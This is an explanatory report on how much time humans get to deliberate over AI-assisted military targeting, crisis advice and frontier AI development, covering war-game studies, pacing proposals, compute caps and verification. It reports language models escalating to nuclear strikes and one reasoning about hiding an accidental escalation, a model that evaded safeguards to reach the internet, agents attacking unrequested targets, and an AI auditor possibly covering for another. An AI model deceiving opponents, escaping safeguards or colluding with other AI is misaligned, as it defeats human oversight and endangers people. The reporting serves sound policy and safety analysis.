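In November 2026 Trump and Xi went further, by Bessent's account. After they met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that both leaders thought people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed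 to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also sets no minimum time for the decision, so an officer could satisfy it by approving an AI's recommendation within a second.

### A minimum time for lethal decisions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants the law to set a minimum time between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes at least five seconds. Current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not specify how long that judgment must take.

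Viteznik takes the figure largely from studies of drivers who have to take back control of a self-driving car. Drivers given less than about three seconds can't form even a basic picture of what is happening. Their understanding improves with more time, but only slowly after about seven seconds. For an upper limit, Viteznik cites combat research in which soldiers identified targets less well when information about positions arrived ten seconds late.

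The driving studies are reasonable evidence that one or two seconds is too short. They are weaker evidence for a minimum of five, because a driver can look through the windscreen, while an officer judging an AI's target may need to ask where the data came from. The combat research concerns old information, so it is little help in judging whether an officer with up-to-date information would benefit from 20 seconds of thought. In one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the operator had just under ten seconds and still fired on a friendly aircraft. Viteznik accepts that five seconds would not have guaranteed a better result, and presents the figure as a minimum that commanders could raise.

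The rule would exempt weapons that stop incoming shells and rockets, some of which have to fire within milliseconds. Commanders could also waive it when operations required it. Viteznik acknowledges that if China or Russia fields weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second wait puts American forces at a disadvantage.

A five-second delay is more serious when the target is faster. In that time a boat at 50 knots travels about 130 metres, while a jet at 900 kilometres an hour travels 1.25 kilometres. Delays are also more serious when there are many targets. If 20 boats attack together and an officer takes five seconds over each, the last decision comes after 100 seconds. If all the delays run at once, the wait is still five seconds, but the officer has only a quarter of a second per boat, which is too short to exercise judgement.

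The five-second pause that ended the worst of the 2010 fall in futures prices stopped both buyers and sellers. ARI's five-second rule would bind only American forces, so commanders facing a fast enemy would have good reason to request waivers. The rule would be most useful where the enemy can't exploit the wait, as when an AI recommends bombing a building that will still be there in an hour, but five seconds is far too short for such decisions.

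### How deadlines changed AI advisers

Leaders in a crisis may also ask an AI what to do, and its advice could slow them down or urge them on. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's move. They then announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the one they had announced.

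The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, with 450 for a first limited nuclear strike, but showed the models only written descriptions. In nine games, the models were told only that play would end by turn 40. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

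GPT-5.2 escalated much further under a deadline. In games without one, its median peak level was 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, above a threat to destroy major cities, and it won six of eight games. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, though its own median peak stayed at around 850. It had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2 and did not predict the change.

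All-out nuclear war occurred only in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, under a rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then on turn 19 of 20 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned the campaign into an attack on the rival's capital and cities.

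Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. It could have told its opponent, but some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that it looked more reckless than it was and could use this to hold on to territory. A real government might be tempted to do the same, which is a weakness of any incident channel that depends on voluntary reports.

The deadlines made waiting pointless for the losing side, much as the approaching limit did for sellers in China in 2016. They did not shorten the time the models had to think on each turn. If leaders react in the same way, a ceasefire with a fixed end date or an ultimatum could bring on the attack it was meant to prevent. A negotiator might do better to extend a pause before either side can see its end.

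Payne's experiment can't prove that the deadlines were responsible, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. Payne told the models in one scenario that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and in another that defeat would bring the imprisonment or execution of their leaders. None of the games without a deadline had such severe stakes. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects, but thinks the deadlines mattered more because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

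The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory. This may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly.

### Asking a model to consider restraint

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) found that users can make a model much less aggressive with simple changes. They adapted an earlier war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had tended to escalate. Copies of one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

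The two changes were lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, and adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | −28% |
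| Told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

When Elbaum and Panter told the model to think about de-escalation, it stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. The countries still became more hostile as the game went on, but their average score on the last day was about 40% lower than with the original instructions. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only about 8%, so the model apparently needed to work through the question itself.

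These changes cost nothing and need no technical skill, so a government that uses a language model in a crisis has little reason not to try them. But anyone who can add an instruction can also remove it or ask for the opposite. The test covered one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without deadlines, the most restrained model lost every time to rivals that had learned they could pressure it. An adviser that always favours restraint may therefore be safe only if the rival's adviser does too, or if the country can accept losing some ground while it waits.

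### What simulated crises can show

The frequency of nuclear war in these games is a poor forecast of real crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but no government has used one in war since 1945. The models faced no real danger and were playing for territory under rules that favoured boldness. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the same US-China crisis to language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive.

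The games also left out the person the AI would be advising. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or might follow it because the deadline was close and nobody had a better idea. Finding out which would require experiments with real officials, who have time for only a few games.

Simulations are better at showing how changing one part of a scenario affects a model's advice. GPT-5.2 looked safe in open-ended games and dangerous in games with deadlines, so a government that tested it only in open-ended games would have missed the danger. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which may behave differently. Before relying on one, a government could simulate each crisis twice, once with a deadline and once without, keeping the threats and stakes the same.

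## Slowing the race to build more capable AI

Governments usually have days or weeks to act in a crisis. They have longer to influence the race to build more capable AI, but how much longer depends on the speed of AI research, much of which AI now does itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

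Suppose a dangerous AI is 24 months of research away, and a government needs 9 months to pass a law and start enforcing it. The government then has 15 months to decide what the law should require. If research goes twice as fast, the AI arrives in 12 months but the law still takes 9, so the government has only 3 months to decide, a fifth of the time it had before. If research goes four times as fast, the AI arrives three months before the government could start enforcing a law, even if it decided immediately.

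### From an open letter to a 14-day wait

The July 2026 statement by AI company employees did not go as far as asking for a slowdown, but in September Amodei (2026) called for an immediate one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, which he said had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

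Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn more from today's models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment) would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that the United States try to coordinate with China.

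*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible US law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of progress. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a period of 14 days.

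Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders worry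 more about how much smarter than people it should become.

### How a waiting period works

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out a waiting period in detail:

1. During training, the developer saves a version of the model and sends an auditor its "hash", a short code calculated from the exact numbers that make up the model. Changing the model changes the code, so the developer can't swap in another version later.
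2. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, the company may use that version only for safety testing. It may go on training the model, but each later version needs its own wait.
3. After the wait, staff can use that version in their research. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

The rule would apply to any model that was substantially more capable than the last one that had completed its waiting period. A company could not avoid it by making many small improvements, because they would eventually add up to a substantial one.

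*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a stricter version. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the companies could use them to build better ones. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals.

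A company that has to wait 60 days to use a new model loses less than 60 days of research, because it can keep using its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company does work that would take 54 days with the new one, so it loses only 6 days. If the new model made research twice as fast as the old one does, the company would lose 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research more when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the risk is greatest.

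### How a compute cap works

A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose these steps for the AI Futures Project:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and which model and data it used.
2. Staff and AI sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Safety work that also makes models more capable counts as capability research.
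3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.
4. The company moves any computing power above the cap to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research.

In one example, a company without a cap spends 66% of its computing power on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. With a cap, those shares become 20% and 51%. The company could earn money from much of the computing power it took away from research, so a cap may cost it less than shutting down the same chips.

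Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that passed off capability research as safety work would then pay for the computing and share what it learned with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid testing the company's latest methods for fear of revealing them.

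### How much time they would buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effects of waiting periods and Anthropic's training delay, based on the project's own model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to extend the analysis to superintelligence.

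| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
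| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay in pre-training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid self-improvement | about 1 year |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, though Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland's estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and Larsen and Dean describe their one-year figure as rough. All the figures depend on one group's model, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

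Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Amodei's view and the model's estimate can both be right, because a company can lose ground to its competitors without slowing the arrival of dangerous AI by much.

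The cap would gain the most time, but much of it would come early, while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by two of the group's members, therefore favours combining the cap, which slows progress immediately, with a waiting period, which has a longer-term effect. Larsen and Dean say even a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

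### Checking that a company has slowed down

Both mechanisms depend on knowing what a company does with its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that even a waiting period requires verifying chip use, because a company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. In the longer version of the compute cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined cheater could defeat their basic system. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

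AI could do much of the checking. A large company runs far too many jobs for people to read, but an AI could label them all and auditors could check a random sample. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job, though the auditors would still have to recognise the mistake. Sampling would also miss any job the company never logged. The AI Futures Project adds that a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory after the auditor has read trade secrets. The human auditors would need a model they had good reason to trust, since a misaligned AI might cover for another one.

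Embedded evaluators could catch some of what isn't in the logs. Amodei wants each leading company to give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. If a company logged a huge job as safety research, an evaluator could read the code, ask the engineers about it and see whether the results were used in the next commercial model.

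In October, Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR. Evaluators can reveal when a company breaks a promise but have no power to enforce it. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Checking whether another country has slowed down is harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as a promising target for verification because inspectors can measure it and few companies have enough of it. But Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly kept going during a pause could take the lead.

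A government could also tamper with monitoring equipment or build a secret site. The AI Futures Project therefore wants stronger tools for a treaty, including devices that monitor data centre networks and modifications that let chips run models for customers but not train them. Engineers still have to develop and test many of these tools. Anthropic notes that verification for earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

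AI might also help governments reach an agreement, through the kind of automated negotiation that Forethought proposes. Suppose one government would accept any cap between 10% and 30%, and the other any cap between 25% and 50%. If both told an AI their limits in confidence, it could suggest a cap between 25% and 30% without revealing either side's full range. This would work only if both governments trusted the AI and gave it their real limits.

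### Using the time for safety research

More time reduces the risk only if researchers use it to make progress, and AI may help them do so. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size commercial models.

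Safety research needs computing power as well as time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled whether to take that power from customers or from capability research. In a case where the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowered the chance to 51%. When the chance started at 25%, it fell to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

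Gan's result suggests that the amount of safety research may matter more than the length of the delay. This result depends on the assumption that more computing power for safety research reliably produces knowledge that makes AI safer. If some problems take years of human thought no matter how many chips are available, delay would be worth more than the model implies.

### A pause, a treaty or a slower race

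Amodei still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it in medicine and elsewhere, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project disagrees mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Just after the July statement, its members were divided on whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. By December, Lifland was recommending pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

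Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States could wait alone. The group estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, though Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a ninefold lead in computing power gives the United States room to slow down. A treaty could allow a delay of years or even decades, but countries might accumulate chips that they weren't using for capability research. If the treaty collapsed, they could switch those chips to that research and advance very quickly.

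Critics in China have called pacing a Cold War tactic, and American proposals give them some grounds. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. The AI Futures Project counts slower progress in China among the benefits of slowing American companies, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. This could easily look to Chinese officials like a plan to preserve the American lead. But the proposed waiting periods and caps would restrict American companies first, and China would have more reason to believe the offer to coordinate if it could verify that those companies had slowed down.

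Other critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of Claude are enough to reach a critical level of capability, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the older models. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one and gives people some time to study it first.

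Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front of the race and persuade competitors to copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this strategy also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Anthropic also has shareholders to satisfy, since it listed on the stock market in November. The day before it announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

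Laws could remove some of that pressure by binding every American company at once, but legislators would have to know what to require. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if no workable rules are ready. Waiting periods and compute caps are at least specific enough to test. Anthropic's trial could show whether outsiders can tell when a company uses a new model for forbidden research, if METR or another evaluator can check.

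## Whether people use extra time to deliberate

Waiting periods for new AI models, delayed nuclear orders and holds on bank payments all rest on the assumption that people make better decisions when they have more time. That was apparently true in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But organisations can also fill the extra time with more work, and recent accounts of how armies choose targets with AI suggest that some do.

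### Five days in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He met his advisers before noon, and by the end of the meeting he had almost decided on an air strike. "We're going to take out these, uh, missiles," he said, according to a transcript from the JFK Library. He had not yet decided whether to also bomb Cuba's airfields or to invade. Four days later he chose a naval blockade instead.

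President Kennedy's advisers changed their minds several times in between. The table draws on Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* and the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

| Date | Where the advisers stood |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 October | Most favoured an air strike |
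| Thursday evening | A majority favoured a blockade, until the president's questions divided them again |
| Friday morning | The national security adviser, treasury secretary, CIA director and top general wanted a strike; the defence secretary and attorney general wanted a blockade |
| Friday afternoon | Support grew for a blockade first, with a strike later if it failed |
| Saturday 20 October | The president chose the blockade; the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted a strike |

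On Friday the advisers split into two groups, one to write a plan for a blockade and the other for a strike, and each then criticised the other's work. That morning General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike, because the missiles would soon be ready to fire. By evening, defence secretary Robert McNamara and others thought a strike could still follow a blockade. The blockade had become much easier to support because it kept the other options open. On Saturday McNamara warned that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best.

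In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), President Kennedy doubted that he would have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours of the Cuban missile crisis. Several members of Congress, who saw the evidence only after he had decided, had suggested a different response, and he thought five days of discussion would have changed their minds too. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, writes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* that Robert Kennedy was sure a choice within 48 hours would have led to an air strike and then an invasion. Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons that the president did not know about.

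John and Robert Kennedy both had reason to make their decisions look wise. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) and an article from the History News Network dispute that Robert consistently opposed an attack. The recording from the first morning is better evidence than the memoir, because it captured what the president thought before he knew how the crisis would end.

George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy could deliberate for so long because the spy plane found the sites before the missiles were ready. Waiting was still risky, because by Saturday intelligence officers counted 16 operational missiles, which the Soviets could fire about 18 hours after deciding to.

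In 1961, President Kennedy had almost three months in office to consider the Bay of Pigs invasion, a landing in Cuba by exiles whom the CIA had trained, but his advisers agreed unanimously on a plan that failed within days. Robert Kennedy concluded that "more than time is necessary" and that a president also needs advisers who disagree. Even in 1962, when a missile shot down an American plane after 11 days of discussion, the president's advisers were at first almost unanimous in wanting to attack Cuba's anti-aircraft sites. The president made them wait and check what had happened to the plane.

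### What experiments on time pressure found

Experiments that vary how much time people get to make decisions have had mixed results. They involve smaller decisions than those made in the Cuban missile crisis, and researchers can't test how a 24-hour deadline would have changed that crisis.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared chess grandmasters' games at normal speed (about three minutes a move) with the same players' games at rapid speed (less than 30 seconds a move). ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) had medical residents in Saudi Arabia diagnose written cases and repeatedly told half of them that they were behind schedule. Norman and colleagues (2014) ran a similar test with about 200 residents in Canada, but asked one group to be quick and the other to be careful and thorough. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict students' results with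 help from an AI that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in some cases.

| Experiment | Measure | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst | Blunders per 1,000 chess moves | about 7 | about 5 |
| ALQahtani and colleagues | Average score for diagnosis | 33% | 51% |
| Norman and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | about 45% | about 45% |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Wrong AI predictions that people rejected | about half | about two-thirds |

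The Canadian residents who tried to be thorough took longer but did no better. Another minute of thought won't help a doctor recognise a disease they don't know, though it lets a chess player examine more moves. The fast group in the Canadian study was also told to be quick but not that it was falling behind, so it may have felt less pressure than the Saudi one. More time seems to help most when people can look for evidence or work through consequences, as Kennedy's advisers did.

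Rastogi's result is the most relevant to AI advisers, because the extra seconds helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Even with the most time, they accepted about a third of the wrong predictions. All four experiments involved decisions that took seconds or minutes, so they are weak evidence about what a government would do with an extra day.

### When commanders use up the time

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Inherent scarcity comes from the situation, such as a missile's flight time, and no commander can change it. Induced scarcity comes from superiors who expect people to keep pace with a machine. For example, a reviewer may rush a decision about a target that might still be there tomorrow because they have another hundred to approve today.

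The average time for each decision depends on the workload:

time per decision = reviewers × hours worked ÷ number of decisions

If analysts propose 20 targets a day, ten reviewers working eight-hour days can give each target four hours of review. If an AI proposes 400, they can give each one 12 minutes, and at 14,400 they can give each one 20 seconds. The decision window for any one target may be as long as before, but the reviewers have too many targets to use all of it.

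People rarely resist this pressure for long, partly because of how organisations assign blame. Amoroso and colleagues note that officers are personally responsible if they wrongly overrule the AI, but can blame the machine if they accept bad advice. People also anchor on the AI's recommendation, meaning they start from it and adjust too little.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, write that overloaded officers are likely to approve many recommendations as a single decision, accept the AI's advice without proper checks, or change its settings so that fewer cases reach them. They conclude that human approval will slow an army down in high-intensity war without giving people real control, and that machines able to kill without that approval are probably inevitable. Their argument is strongest for fast-moving battles among large numbers of drones, and much weaker for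 a building that an army could bomb next week, because a commander can approve fewer targets.

### Target approval in Gaza

Most of the evidence about Israel's use of AI in Gaza comes from unnamed officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. They alleged that Israeli forces used AI systems to produce lists of targets, which people then reviewed. According to reports cited by Amoroso and colleagues, the number of targets produced rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, roughly a 730-fold increase. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, made the same comparison in a 2023 newspaper interview.

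One unnamed officer compared the work to a factory and said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender's error rate was about 10%, according to the reports. Checking the target's sex would miss nearly all of those errors, because a man with no link to Hamas would pass.

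Hill and Gerras quote an officer who said another 36,000 targets were always waiting. Reviewing that many would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An army that wanted ten-minute reviews would have needed many more reviewers or a much shorter list.

The 100 targets a day came from a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which mainly proposed buildings, while the 20-second reviews concerned people listed by a different system, Lavender. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorists. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' accounts are accurate, the AI saved a great deal of work, and the military used the time saved to attack more targets.

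### The first day of the Iran war

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026, about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. The forces used Maven, an AI system that combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

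Planners could have prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long people spent reviewing them. But one strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. Because the school was not going to move, planners could have checked the target against recent images before the war began, when a delay of a few hours would have done little harm.

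It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). If he is right, human approval did not prevent the mistake. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September had warned that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

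Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These checks could catch an old photograph that a tired officer would miss. But the checks alone do not give the officer more time, and commanders could treat a more reliable system as a reason to approve targets faster.

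### Limits on how much one person reviews

The simplest way to protect time for judgement is to cap the number of decisions a person may make in a day. In the 1980s, journalists found that overworked cervical cancer screeners in American laboratories, some of them paid by the slide, were missing cancers. Federal rules now limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours.

A small 2015 experiment with radiologists supports the idea behind the cap. Five radiologists each read 12 body scans at their usual speed and another 12 at twice that speed. They missed something important in 10% of the scans at normal speed and about 27% at double speed. The experiment did not test a cap, and a limit of 100 slides could still be too high for some screeners.

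A military cap would have to count targets rather than approvals. Otherwise, officers could bundle 50 targets into one decision, as Hill and Gerras expect. The cap would also create a queue, which is acceptable if commanders choose the most important targets first, but they would be under pressure to raise the limit whenever the queue grew. No army appears to have published a test of such a cap.

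### Pauses before and after a decision

Surgeons have tried required pauses on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes a team stop three times, including just before the first cut, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. A 2009 study found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Ontario had made the practice compulsory, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without stopping to think.

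Pauses can also make people rely less on AI. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion, some had to make their own choice before seeing it, and some had to ask to see it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the AI's answer with an explanation. People still followed some wrong suggestions, and they disliked the designs that helped most, which might also lead an army under pressure to remove them.

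The pause has to come while people can still change the outcome. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, give the example of an AI agent that chooses an outside software component and then builds and tests a program around it. If a developer reviews the choice at the end, reversing it may mean redoing most of the work, but if the agent stops too early, the developer may not know enough to judge it. The paper proposes pausing agents before important decisions, but only when the benefit justifies the interruption.

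Their November 2026 paper presents a vision and a literature review but no trial. The review covers 20 sources on slow software development, 12 of them from outside academic publishing, and most assume that people write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before decisions with continuous monitoring and with review after the work is finished. Until someone makes that comparison, the best timing is a matter of judgement.

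A pause could also come after a strike has gone wrong. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) objects that no US rule requires a halt, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians. Such a halt could not have saved the children killed in Minab, but it might have prevented another strike based on the same outdated data. It would be easiest to apply to fixed targets, and commanders would resist it most during a major offensive.

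### Practising disagreement

People also have to know how to use a pause. Kennedy's advisers worked out their method during the crisis, when they wrote competing plans and criticised each other's. A government could practise this beforehand, with a real time limit and at least one person assigned to argue against the favoured plan. Amoroso and colleagues similarly want officers trained to question an AI's advice as well as operate the system, though they report no trial of such training.

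The best evidence for this kind of training comes from American veterans' hospitals. Surgical teams there learned to hold briefings before operations and to challenge one another when they saw a risk. In a 2010 study, deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had completed the training and by 7% in 34 that had not. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, so the better-run ones may have trained first. The results also may not carry over to nuclear crises, because surgical teams repeat similar operations every week and most leaders will never face a second nuclear crisis.

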